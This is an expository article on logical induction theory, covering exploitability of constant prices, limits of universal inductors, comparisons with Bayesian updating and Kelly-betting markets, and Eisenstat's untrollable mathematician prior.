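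P_∞ limits the trader's gains in some worlds. If the string of all zeros has a limiting probability of 2%, a dollar never buys more than 50 shares of any of its prefixes. However, P_∞ also assigns positive total probability to a set of strings that each have probability zero, and the trader's worth is unbounded in every one of those. The trader therefore still exploits P_∞ even if we require its worth to be unbounded with positive probability, as measured by P_∞ itself.

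The other proposal is that the trader's worth must tend to infinity in some world, not just reach ever higher peaks. This excludes the trader in the tree. In each world, only one of the 1,024 claims at depth 10 is true, so the trader is one dollar behind on the other 1,023 days it spends there and its peaks never last.

Eisenstat argued that constant prices still fail after this change, because a more patient trader beats them. This trader looks for sentences φ_1, φ_2, … such that, for each n, the claim "φ_1 to φ_n are all true" costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and it spends 2^(−n) dollars on each of these claims. Each purchase brings at least one share, and the purchases cost at most a dollar in total. In a world where every φ_n is true, the trader holds more and more winning shares and never has to sell them.

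The trader sees prices only to finite precision, so it may find out later that a claim it bought was too expensive. It then sells that claim and all the later ones that depend on it, gets its money back because prices are constant, and tries another sentence. As its checks become more precise, it eventually settles on a suitable sequence. Eisenstat offered this as a sketch and thought that making the trades continuous would be routine.

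The two proposals work if we combine them and require a trader's worth to tend to infinity across a set of worlds with positive probability. Any trade has value zero at the prices when it is made. If those prices are coherent and never change, the trader's worth averages out to zero across all worlds, weighted by their probability. A trader that is never more than a dollar behind can then be $99 ahead in at most 1% of worlds on any given day. If its worth tended to infinity in 5% of worlds, on some day it would be $99 ahead in more than 1% of all worlds, which contradicts the 1% bound. The same reasoning applies to any positive probability and any limit on losses, so P_∞ passes the combined test.

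Abram Demski has described an unpublished, weaker criterion of this kind, which requires traders to actually make the money and allows constant prices. As he remembers the result, any method that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. He credits Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. He added that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and when someone later asked for a write-up, he had not produced one.

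If Demski is right, constant prices pass the test only when someone has chosen them to suit a particular theory. P_∞ for Peano arithmetic prices every theorem of arithmetic at a dollar on the first day, before the deductive process has output anything. Those prices have the theorems built in instead of learning them from the deductive process, and they would be wrong for a theory with different theorems. Demski finds the exploitability of P_∞ puzzling but not damning, and thinks the 2016 paper should have concentrated on methods that work for every deductive process.

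### Which limit the prices reach

Proofs determine the limiting price of every theorem and every refutable sentence. The limiting price of an undecidable sentence must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but its exact value depends on the inductor's construction.

The order in which the published algorithm lists its traders is one such influence. In a simple example, only two traders bet on an undecidable sentence φ, each with a budget of one dollar. The first trader on the list stakes everything on φ whenever it costs less than 85 cents, and the third stakes everything against φ whenever it costs more than 15 cents. The trading firm gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16, so they have 25 cents and 6.25 cents to bet. Their trades balance at a price of 80 cents, with 0.3125 shares on each side. If the two traders swap places on the list, the price is 20 cents. Traders further down the list can also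 move the price, but they have less money to do so. If φ were a theorem, the trader betting against it would eventually lose its stake, and the order would stop mattering.

*What are universal inductors again* describes a construction for universal inductors, which are logical inductors over infinite bit strings and start with no theorems. Every bit that no trader has yet considered starts with a 50% chance of being 1, but trading can move the limiting prices away from this starting point.

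Eisenstat proved that a designer can choose where some of the prices end up. Suppose we want the claim "the first bit is 1" to have a limiting price of 70 cents. We add a trader with a much larger budget than the other traders, which buys the claim below 70 cents and sells it above 70 cents. If it buys a share at 60 cents, it gains 40 cents in worlds where the bit is 1 and loses 60 cents in worlds where it is 0. If we weight these worlds at 70% and 30%, its average gain is 10 cents.

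The other traders' copies can lose at most two dollars in total and the firm never gets a dollar ahead, so the new trader never gains more than three dollars in any world. Since its weighted average is never negative, its losses in the other worlds can't exceed seven dollars, so it never runs out of money. If the price settled below 70 cents, the trader would keep buying and gain without limit in worlds where the bit is 1, which can't happen in this market. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, rules out a price that settles above 70 cents. Eisenstat believed this was the first construction in which anyone knew the limiting probability of a particular undecidable sentence.

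His theorem covers any finite number of such claims at once. Given any probability distribution over infinite strings, some inductor's limit matches it as closely as we like on all of those claims. But for some distributions, no inductor's limit comes close on every event. Some strings are so complicated that no program can find their bits, even by guessing and revising each guess finitely often. If an inductor's limit gave such a string positive probability, then after some prefix the string would have more than half of the remaining probability. A program could then find each later bit by guessing which value has more than half, and revising the guess as the inductor's prices settle. No such program exists, so every inductor's limit gives the string probability zero.

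Averaging logical inductors also shows that a market with good limiting prices can be exploitable. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question from Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. Let each sentence χ_n be true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. The first inductor's price for χ_n approaches 50 cents. The second inductor can't be exploited by traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, so its price for χ_n approaches the true value, zero or a dollar. The average is then close to 25 cents when χ_n is false and 75 cents when it is true. A trader who sells at the low price and buys at the high one gains about 25 cents each time.

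The averaged prices still converge to the average of the two limits. Some other inductor might have that average as its limit, but this can't hold for every weighting of two different limits, because there are uncountably many weightings and only countably many programs. A comment on the same post leaves open whether it holds when the weights are computable.

### Comparing one limit with another

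To judge how much these differences matter, we need a way to compare distributions over infinite strings. One distribution dominates another if, for some fixed C > 0, it gives every finite prefix more than C times the probability that the other does. If C is 1/1,000, for example, the first distribution may give a prefix a lower probability than the second does, but always by less than a factor of 1,000, however long the prefix is.

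The usual benchmark is the universal semimeasure M, which underlies Solomonoff's method of prediction. M(σ) is the chance that a universal computer's output begins with the string σ when its program is made of random coin tosses. Simple strings get more weight because short programs print them. M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs stop printing, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ).

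Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M when the bits are symbols that don't appear in the theory's axioms. M dominates the distribution of fair coin tosses, so P_∞ must give positive probability to a set of infinite strings that each have probability zero.

The domination is strict, meaning that M doesn't dominate P_∞. Let the bits stand for the truth values of sentences of arithmetic. P_∞ gives positive probability to the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true together, but M can't. A program can approximate M from below, so if M gave positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, a randomised program could produce one with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. As we add axioms, M's probability that they are all true falls to zero, while that of P_∞ stays above a fixed positive number. We therefore can't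 get sensible beliefs about arithmetic by conditioning M on one more axiom each day, since we would be dividing by probabilities that approach zero.

M also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, but any two versions of M dominate each other, so the choice changes probabilities by at most a constant factor. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant asked whether the limits of any two universal inductors, P_∞ and P′_∞, also dominate each other, meaning that there is always an ε > 0 such that P′_∞(σ) > ε·P_∞(σ) for every prefix σ. If they do, trader order would change the limiting probabilities by at most a constant factor; otherwise, two inductors could both meet the criterion even though the ratio between their probabilities grows without bound for longer and longer strings.

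Eisenstat's construction doesn't settle this, because a counterexample needs a single pair of inductors whose disagreement grows without bound. The construction can produce one inductor that gives a claim 99% and another that gives it 1%, and can make the gap as wide as we like, but each such pair might still differ by only a finite factor.

Giving the traders more computing time doesn't obviously help either. If the proof sketched in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* is right, a polynomial-time inductor's prices on a sparse set of days form an exponential-time inductor with the same limit. The extra time would then produce no new limits.

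The comparison with M also doesn't suggest an easy proof that the answer is yes. Approximations to M only rise, so once a trader sees that a string's probability should be at least a certain value, that lower bound is permanent. An inductor's price for the same string can rise and later fall, so a trader who bought because of the higher price may have paid too much.

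## Whether the market hides a prior updated by Bayes' rule

Solomonoff's method uses the universal semimeasure as a prior, a probability distribution that a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence, and derives all later beliefs by conditioning that prior on observations. A logical inductor looks similar in some ways, since money moves towards successful traders much as a Bayesian's confidence moves towards successful hypotheses. If the market were updating a hidden prior by Bayes' rule, that prior would explain all its prices, and the existing theory of Bayesian learning would apply to it.

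### What a Bayesian account would supply

A standard Bayesian starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each hypothesis H assigns a probability to everything that might be observed. After observing E, the Bayesian multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to E, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E).

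The prior and the evidence therefore determine every later belief.

*Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) breaks this doctrine into five assumptions. Beliefs change over time, and at each moment they obey the probability axioms. Only observations change beliefs, and an observed proposition gets probability 1. Observing ψ does not change any probability conditional on ψ, an assumption Demski calls rigidity.

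A logical inductor satisfies the probability axioms only approximately before the limit, and its prices can change when a trader finishes a calculation, even if no new theorem has been published. It also violates rigidity. Suppose that on day 100 ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, so the price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. If the deductive process publishes ψ on day 101, a Bayesian would then give φ a probability of 60%, but the inductor might price φ at 72 cents because a trader has also worked out something else about it.

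In the simplest Bayesian account, a market's prices always come from one fixed prior, conditioned on the theorems published so far. This account fails when the deductive process never publishes anything. With nothing to condition on, the prices never change, and the trader that works through the tree of undecidable sentences exploits them. A Bayesian account of logical induction therefore has to count the inductor's own computation as evidence.

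### Two bettors who reproduce Bayes' rule

Some markets follow Bayes' rule exactly. In these markets, every trader bets by the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm. A trader who believes an event has probability p and can buy shares in it at a lower price q stakes the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q). If p is below q, they stake (q − p)/q on the event not happening.

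Suppose two bettors have $50 each, and one assigns an event probability 0.8 while the other assigns it 0.4. Their orders balance at 60 cents a share. The first bettor stakes half her money, $25, and gets 41⅔ shares. The second stakes a third of his, $16.67, on shares that pay if the event doesn't happen. These cost 40 cents each, so he also gets 41⅔.

If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with $66.67 and the second with $33.33, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the money. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two beliefs would have forecast 0.6 and would now give the first belief a weight of 0.5 · 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3. If the bettors keep their beliefs for a second event of the same type, the new price is 66.7 cents, which is also the Bayesian's new forecast. If the first event had not happened, the bettors would hold 1/4 and 3/4 of the money, which also matches Bayes' rule.

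*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this for any number of bettors. The price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the factor that Bayes' rule would apply to the probability of the corresponding hypothesis. The paper also limits how much worse the market's forecasts can be than those of its best bettor. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of ln(1/p) when something happens to which it gave probability p. Then the market's total penalty exceeds that of a bettor who started with a share w of the money by at most ln(1/w). For our two bettors, this limit is about 0.69, however long they bet and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

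In a simulation with 100 bettors whose beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 1, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth then closely followed the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior, with a peak near 2/3.

The match doesn't depend on anyone consciously following the Kelly rule. Whatever their reasons for betting, any bettor who can't go broke has an implied belief equal to the price times the factor by which their wealth would grow if the event happened. In the example, 60% times 66.67/50 is 80%, the first bettor's belief. Each bettor therefore acts like a hypothesis for one round, as long as every bet is settled before the next one begins. However, this implied belief may depend on the price.

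### Why traders are not hypotheses

The market follows Bayes' rule less closely when bettors take account of the price. Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to holding a belief between one's own and the market's. If our two bettors stake half as much, the price is still 60 cents, but they bet as if their probabilities were 0.7 and 0.5. After the event happens, they have 58% and 42% of the money instead of 67% and 33%.

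In a second simulation, 100 bettors each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event whose true probability was 50%. The price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled, but it closely tracked a modified frequency in which each round counted 4% less than the round after it, a discount tuned by hand to fit.

A Bayesian hypothesis's predictions don't depend on the weights of the other hypotheses, whereas traders in logical induction can respond to prices in any continuous way. A trader that buys φ below 40 cents and sells it above 60 doesn't predict whether φ is true, but it forces prices to converge, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't do.

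*Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a Bayesian who believes that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, when it is actually fair. The numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often, and each time, both hypotheses return to 50%. The next toss moves them to 67% and 33%, so the weights never settle. If a logical inductor priced the two hypotheses, a trader could profit from these swings, so the prices would have to settle even though both hypotheses are wrong.

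A Bayesian can reply by including more hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any fixed bias by predicting heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, heads 125 times, tails 625 times, and so on. At the end of the second, third and fourth runs, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 19%, 83% and 17%, and the swings continue forever. One could add a hypothesis for this pattern too, and Demski doesn't claim that the critic of Bayes always wins this exchange. A Bayesian's prior gives probability 1 to the Bayesian's beliefs settling down, but they may not settle if the actual sequence falls in the remaining set of probability 0.

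Traders also don't need to assign a probability to every sentence. Suppose that under one sentence a program outputs 0 on input 7, and under another it outputs 1. The sentences can't both be true, so if their shares cost 70 and 50 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and owe at most a dollar, without any idea what the program outputs. Bayes' rule couldn't update a hypothesis that hadn't specified a probability for the output when the output became known.

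Finally, many bets are never settled. Kelly bettors exchange money when an outcome becomes known, but a sentence may be undecidable, and a trader can profit by selling its shares before the outcome is known. A trader's wealth may also differ between worlds. After spending 40 cents of its dollar on a share of φ, it has $1.60 in worlds where φ is true and 60 cents in the others. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis only one weight, and there is no obvious way to turn these two amounts into a single weight.

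### Changing one's mind without new evidence

According to a classic argument, a reasoner who doesn't update by conditioning can be made to lose money. Suppose you price φ given ψ at 60 cents, but a bookie knows that you will raise φ to 70 cents if you learn ψ. She pays you 60 cents for a bet on φ that is refunded if ψ is false. If ψ is true, she sells the bet back to you for 70 cents. With ψ priced at 50 cents, she can also buy a tenth of a share of "not ψ" for 5 cents, which leaves her 5 cents ahead whether ψ is true or false.

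Demski objects that the bookie needs to know how you will update. If you might move to either 70 or 50 cents and she can't tell which, she doesn't know which side of the bet to take. The argument therefore rules out only predictable departures from conditioning. In logical induction, the bookies are traders that run in polynomial time. They can't in general compute the market's next prices in advance, so prices can move in ways that conditioning doesn't explain.

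The philosopher Richard Jeffrey reached much the same position, which he called radical probabilism, without any interest in logical uncertainty. He kept the first two of Demski's assumptions and dropped the other three. His best-known rule gives up only the demand for certainty. If an experience changes the probability of ψ to c, the new probability of φ is

c · P(φ | ψ) + (1 − c) · P(φ | not ψ).

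For example, a quick test might make you 95% sure that a number is prime. If φ has probability 60% when the number is prime and 20% when it isn't, φ should now have probability 58%. Jeffrey treated this rule as one permissible way to update, and also allowed updates that change the conditional probabilities.

Critics can reply that any change of mind is a Bayesian update if we choose the evidence suitably. If the price of φ rises from 60 to 90 cents, it is as if the inductor had observed something six times as probable when φ is true as when it is false. Demski accepts that we can describe any change this way unless the old price was zero, but points out that we need the new price to calculate the factor of six. An ordinary Bayesian gets the factor from the prior and uses it to work out the new belief. The published inductor instead searches for prices at which the traders' orders have almost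 no effect, and several sets of prices may qualify, so it has no such factor before it finds the new prices.

Another suggestion is that the inductor is a Bayesian whose evidence we can't see. Demski compares this to a perfectly rational roommate, whose opinions seem to drift because you don't see all the observations behind them. This explains why the beliefs change without visible evidence, but not why they should converge or be calibrated. Suppose claims priced at 80 cents turn out to be true 90% of the time. A trader who keeps buying them gains 10 cents a share on average, and the buying pushes the price up. Nothing similar corrects a hidden Bayesian's beliefs unless it is built into the prior.

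### Conditioning within a day and thinking between days

Logical induction keeps one part of Bayes' rule, conditional prices. A logical inductor's prices given ψ also form a logical inductor, but this theorem is about the whole sequence of prices. It doesn't imply that the price of φ given ψ on day 100 is a forecast of the price of φ on day 101. Suppose that conditional price is 60 cents on day 100, and ψ is later proved. The price of ψ then approaches a dollar, and the prices of φ with and without the condition approach each other, but both can be far from 60 cents.

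Another part that survives is the rule that one shouldn't expect to change one's mind in a particular direction. Garrabrant and colleagues call their version the theorem of no expected net update. It says that

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) → 0,

where f(n) is a suitable later day and φ_n is the nth sentence in an efficiently written sequence. For example, a market that expects tomorrow's price of φ to be either 90 or 30 cents, with equal probability, should price it at about 60 cents today.

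Suppose the market prices φ at 60 cents today, but its expected price for tomorrow is 70 cents. A trader can buy a share of φ for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a promise to pay tomorrow's price. Tomorrow it sells the share, pays the holder of the promise what it received, and keeps 10 cents. To rule out this profit, today's price must equal the expected price for tomorrow. An ordinary Bayesian satisfies this rule exactly, because today's probability is the average of the possible conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. But a price can satisfy the rule without being conditioned on relevant evidence. For example, a price that moved up or down by 10 cents at the toss of a fair coin would satisfy the rule until the price reached 0 or 100 cents.

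Universal inductors make the relation to Bayes' rule clearer. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions P_1, P_2, … over infinite bit strings. Its prices must form a logical inductor over a deductive process that never outputs anything, with "the kth bit is 1" as the kth basic claim. Every P_n obeys the probability axioms exactly, so we can condition it in the ordinary way. Scott Garrabrant proposed these inductors in 2016 as a step towards updateless choice, but they didn't achieve it.

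To get a logical inductor over a particular theory, we match the theory's basic sentences to bits, and condition P_n on the list of theorems published by day n. One universal inductor can serve both Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose it gives the first two bits these probabilities:

| First and second bit | Day 100 | Day 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30% | 36% |
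| 1 and 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 0 and 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 0 and 0 | 40% | 40% |

On day 100, the probability that the second bit is 1 is 30/50, or 60%, for a theory that has proved that the first bit is 1, and 10/50, or 20%, for a theory that has proved that the first bit is 0. Both numbers follow from the day-100 column by Bayes' rule. On day 101, the first theory's number rises to 36/48, or 75%, although neither theory has proved anything new. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this change from one column to the next.

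The limiting distribution P_∞ is another candidate for the hidden prior, although an inductor only approaches P_∞ rather than starting with it, as a Bayesian does with a prior. In an early version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a computable approximation to a distribution that dominates the universal semimeasure. But different inductors can approach different limits, and nobody knows whether these limits always dominate one another.

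The limits obey the probability axioms partly because the theory builds classical logic into its rules for trading, as Demski (2025) points out in *Market Logic I*. An earlier draft let traders exchange one share of a sentence and one of its negation for a dollar. If the shares cost 50 and 45 cents, a trader makes 5 cents on each pair, so the prices have to approach a total of one dollar. The published version has the same effect because it lets traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a claim and its negation needn't add up to a dollar, but conditioning on the missing assumption restores ordinary probabilities.

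### Mercury's orbit and credit for old facts

Astronomers had known of an excess drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Albert Einstein worked out in 1915 that general relativity explains it. Physicists still counted the match as strong support for the new theory, although under Bayes' rule such old evidence could not raise the theory's probability, because the drift already had probability 1.

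What Einstein learned was that his equations imply the drift, much as the person in Corfield's example learned that the cone formula gives the area of the ring. A logical inductor can be unsure of such an implication until someone does the calculation. Suppose general relativity starts at 10%. If it is true, its equations must give the observed drift. If it is false, suppose there is a 5% chance that they match the drift anyway. Finding that they match should then raise its probability to

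0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 · 0.05) ≈ 69%.

A logical inductor can represent this reasoning because it can assign prices between 0 and 1 to both the theory and the result of the calculation. But the criterion doesn't guarantee sensible values for the 10% and the 5% on any given day.

The market has a version of the problem too when a theory is entirely new. A trader that bets according to general relativity might join only after the drift in Mercury's orbit is known. By then, "Mercury's orbit drifts by this much" already costs a dollar, so the trader can earn money only on questions that are still unsettled, such as how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. A Bayesian who had included general relativity from the start would have given it credit for Mercury when the drift was discovered.

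Other traders can partly compensate for this. If theories that explain old puzzles have usually made good predictions later, a trader can learn that pattern and buy shares in general relativity as soon as someone does the calculation. This requires enough earlier cases in which the predictions were settled. Demski says his earlier attempt to use logical induction to understand the problem of old evidence left parts of it open.

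### A market for every logical inductor

The published algorithm builds a logical inductor out of a market of traders. In 2019, John Wentworth wanted to show that, conversely, every logical inductor can be represented as such a market, much as classic theorems of decision theory represent any agent with suitably consistent preferences as maximising expected utility.

Wentworth's proof adds one more trader, which takes the opposite side of the efficient traders' combined trade in every sentence on every day, so supply always equals demand. For example, if the efficient traders together want to buy three shares of φ at the inductor's prices, the extra trader sells them three. It loses whatever the others gain. Wentworth argues that these gains are bounded because no efficient trader exploits the prices, so a finite budget can cover the extra trader's losses.

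With infinitely many traders, this last step needs more care. Wentworth requires the traders' total budget to be finite, which limits their losses but not their gains. If the kth trader has weight 2^(−k) and can gain up to 2^k dollars, each trader can add a dollar to the total, so the total has no limit. We can repair the proof by giving each trader a weight that is small enough relative to its largest possible gain, though these weights may not be computable.

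A deeper weakness is that the extra trader takes the other side of every trade at any price, so supply and demand would balance at every price. To single out the inductor's prices, the trader would also have to buy below them and sell above them. It would then need those prices built in, and the market would explain very little about where they come from. The traders also still lack most of what would make them Bayesian hypotheses.

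### What a representation theorem would have to show

A satisfactory theorem would have to identify the evidence behind each price change, including changes that come from computation. It would also have to give the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis without using the new prices. Otherwise it would only redescribe the changes, like saying that a price move from 60 to 90 cents multiplies the odds by six.

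The market's prices couldn't match the Bayesian's beliefs exactly on every day, because a logical inductor remains one if we change all its prices on finitely many days, and no sensible prior would reproduce arbitrary changes. We could at most prove that the difference shrinks to zero. We would also need to account for traders that respond to prices, perhaps by showing that some fixed set of hypotheses has the same effect on the market.

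An equally important converse would show that updating a prior of the right type produces prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even in worlds to which the prior gave probability 0. The theorem should also establish how far an inductor's prices determine the prior behind them. In the expected-utility theorem, an agent's preferences determine its utilities once we choose a zero point and a unit, but a market's prices might be compatible with very different priors. A more modest goal is a single computable prior with just one of the inductor's advantages, such as beliefs that converge even when someone else chooses which proofs the reasoner sees.

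## A Bayesian prior that selected proofs cannot sway for ever

Someone who tells an ordinary Bayesian only true implications can push its probabilities up and down forever. Sam Eisenstat has found a computable prior that avoids this, with probabilities that converge even when someone else chooses which proofs to present. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

### Moving a belief with true statements

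Suppose a mathematician gives φ and ψ probability 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so the four combinations of truth values have probability 1/4 each. Learning that φ implies ψ rules out the combination in which φ is true and ψ is false. φ is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3. If the mathematician learned that ψ implies φ instead, that would rule out the combination in which ψ is true and φ is false, and the probability of φ would rise to 2/3.

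Learning "φ implies ψ" multiplies the odds of φ by P(ψ | φ), which is 1/2 here, because the implication holds automatically when φ is false. Learning that φ also implies a second unrelated sentence lowers the probability of φ to 1/5, and ten such implications in total lower it to 1/1,025. Twenty implications in the other direction would then raise it to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Demski calls a person who selects proofs to sway the prior in this way a troll.

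The troll never lies, but it leaves out relevant statements. If a prover followed "φ implies ψ" with "not φ implies ψ", the probability of φ would return to 1/2, because the two statements together are equivalent to ψ.

The individual updates are reasonable. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds that conclusion hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

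### Why the troll never runs out of implications

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski gives a general argument that he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The argument assumes that a program can compute the mathematician's probabilities, that these probabilities are consistent with the meaning of "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability zero.

For any φ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll looks for a theorem ψ that the mathematician considers at most 50% likely given φ. Since ψ is a theorem, so is "φ implies ψ", whatever φ is. The troll announces the implication without mentioning that ψ is a theorem, and the mathematician's odds on φ fall by at least half.

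Such a ψ must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 50% given φ, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 50%, because its negation is a theorem. A program that always halts could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by comparing their probabilities with 50%. Logicians have proved that no such program exists. The updated probabilities satisfy the same three assumptions, so the troll can repeat the trick. To raise φ's probability, the troll picks a refutable ψ and announces "ψ implies φ".

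If φ is undecidable, its probability may never converge. If φ is a theorem, the troll can make the mathematician almost certain that φ is false before anyone proves it.

Demski originally studied a mathematician who conditions on "ψ is provable" instead of on ψ. He wanted an agent to respond to each proof in the way its earlier self would have endorsed, which led him to Bayesian updating. The troll can still manipulate the probabilities of a wide range of sentences, and can make some of them swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

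Demski sketches a proof in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) that a mathematician cannot escape even a very simple troll by predicting it, although a fully expected announcement changes nothing. This troll goes through all the theorems ψ_1, ψ_2, … of Peano arithmetic and announces "φ implies ψ_n" for each. Together, these announcements multiply the odds of φ by the probability, given φ, that all the theorems used so far are true. That probability falls towards zero, and the odds of φ fall with it. If it stayed above some positive number, the prior would give positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which no computable prior can do.

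The odds of φ therefore fall to zero even if the mathematician predicts each announcement better than the last. For example, the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but the first 999 multiply to 1/1,000. The mathematician can still lose with much more computing power than the troll. Knowing a theorem before the troll uses it does help, provided the mathematician didn't find it by anticipating the troll.

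Demski was less worried about hostile people than about an agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

### Eisenstat's random prover

Eisenstat's prior starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive weight. A random process repeatedly draws a sentence from μ, forever, and keeps it unless propositional logic alone shows that it contradicts the sentences already kept. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually kept. With probability 1, the process keeps exactly one of φ and its negation.

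The sampling method comes from an earlier prior by Demski. Eisenstat treated the order of the draws as the order in which a prover announces sentences. If the prover first announces "φ implies ψ", the mathematician conditions on that sentence having been drawn first, which is more specific than conditioning on its being true. After n announcements, the mathematician's beliefs come from fixing the first n draws and continuing to sample.

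Suppose that φ, ψ and their negations are equally likely draws and that everything else has negligible weight. After the announcement "φ implies ψ", φ is true if the next draw is φ, and false if it is "not φ" or "not ψ". If the draw is ψ, φ still has an even chance. The probability of φ is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5%, compared with 33.3% for the first mathematician.

While φ is consistent with the troll's announcements, the chance that the next draw is φ never falls below μ(φ), because rejecting other sentences can only raise it. The probability of φ therefore stays at or above μ(φ). For the same reason, it can't exceed 1 − μ(not φ) while "not φ" is still possible. If both weights are 1%, the probability of φ stays between 1% and 99%, however many implications the troll announces.

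As with plausible worlds, the check is only propositional so that a program can carry it out. A program can use a truth table to test whether finitely many sentences contradict one another by propositional logic, although this may take exponential time, but it cannot decide in general whether they do so by a longer proof in arithmetic. With the weaker check, a program can compute every probability to any desired accuracy. For example, if φ and its negation each have weight 1%, the chance that neither has appeared after 1,000 draws is below 1 in 20,000, so stopping there introduces very little error.

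Demski also presented the result as a series of drawings, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). One commenter calls the solution "a bit cheaty", because the mathematician never suspects the troll. The mathematician is like someone who watches another person pick only blue balls from a pit and still expects the next pick to be random.

Another commenter objects that μ protects very few sentences well. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. A troll might still push any of the others below 1% or above 99%, but can't keep doing so forever, because all the probabilities converge.

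### Convergence in any order

If the announcements ever prove or refute φ, its probability goes to 1 or 0 and stays there. The case where they never settle φ is harder, and the argument below shows that the probability of φ still eventually stops changing by one percentage point or more. For one step, the argument uses a simpler version from a comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

1. Suppose μ(φ) is 1%. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes φ and has so much of the weight that all the sentences outside it have less than 0.01% between them.
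2. Draw repeatedly from μ, counting rejected draws too. The chance that φ comes up before any sentence outside Φ is more than 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001), or about 99%. When φ comes up, the mathematician either keeps it, which makes it true, or rejects it because the earlier sentences have already refuted it.
3. If Φ contains N sentences, they have at most 2^N combinations of truth values. Announcements can rule out combinations but can't bring them back. After some day n, they therefore rule out no more.
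4. Compare the sampling on day n with the sampling on any later day, using the same random draws for both. Until a draw falls outside Φ, the mathematician keeps and rejects the same sentences on both days, because only the surviving combinations matter. The two samplings therefore agree about φ more than 99% of the time, and its probabilities on the two days differ by less than one percentage point.

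A smaller margin requires a larger Φ and perhaps a later day, but the argument is the same, so the probability converges.

The order of the announcements doesn't affect the limit. Two provers who eventually announce the same sentences eventually rule out the same combinations within Φ, so their listeners end up with the same probabilities. If they announce every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a probability distribution over the complete and consistent extensions of arithmetic, even though the mathematician checked only propositional consistency.

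As with a logical inductor, no computable function can bound how long this takes for every theorem.

### Compared with a logical inductor

Eisenstat's prior is not a logical inductor, because its probabilities never change if the prover never announces anything, and a trader can exploit constant prices. It still shares several properties with logical inductors.

| Property | Logical inductor | Eisenstat's prior |
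|---|---|---|
| Computability | Proved | Proved, to any desired accuracy |
| Coherence at finite times | Proved approximately, with errors that vanish eventually | Proved exactly for propositional logic; refuted for other logical relations under some choices of μ, unknown for the rest |
| Non-dogmatism about single sentences | Proved in the limit | Proved on every day |
| Non-dogmatism about infinite theories | Proved in the limit | Refuted |
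| Learning statistical patterns | Proved | Refuted for some choices of μ, unknown for the rest |
| Accurate beliefs about its own probabilities | Proved, except in borderline cases | Refuted for some choices of μ, unknown for the rest |

The prior is exactly coherent on the first day, which is an advantage over an inductor, whose early prices can be arbitrarily bad. But exact coherence also rules out some reasonable uncertainty. The prior must give probability 1 to every formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that is true under all assignments of truth values, even if the formula is so long that checking it is impractical.

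The prior is non-dogmatic about single sentences, since each sentence's probability has a positive lower bound, but not about every infinite set of sentences. Without announcements, it gives probability zero to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, because it is computable. A universal inductor also starts with no theorems, but its limiting prices give those axioms together a positive probability.

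Learning depends on μ. Call a sentence basic if it is not built from others with "and", "or" and "not", and suppose μ treats every basic sentence and its negation alike. By symmetry, any basic sentence that no announcement has mentioned has a probability of exactly 50%. If a prover reveals the truth values of the unconstrained symbols b_1 to b_1000, b_1001 stays at 50% whether all of them are true or only 900. An inductor would learn either pattern, provided that no efficient rule could predict the exceptions in the second case.

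The same symmetry affects logical relations. A program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, but if the claims that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 are both new basic sentences, this prior gives a 25% chance that both are true. The prior reflects this conflict only after an announcement that the claims exclude each other. An inductor can learn the general pattern from earlier cases.

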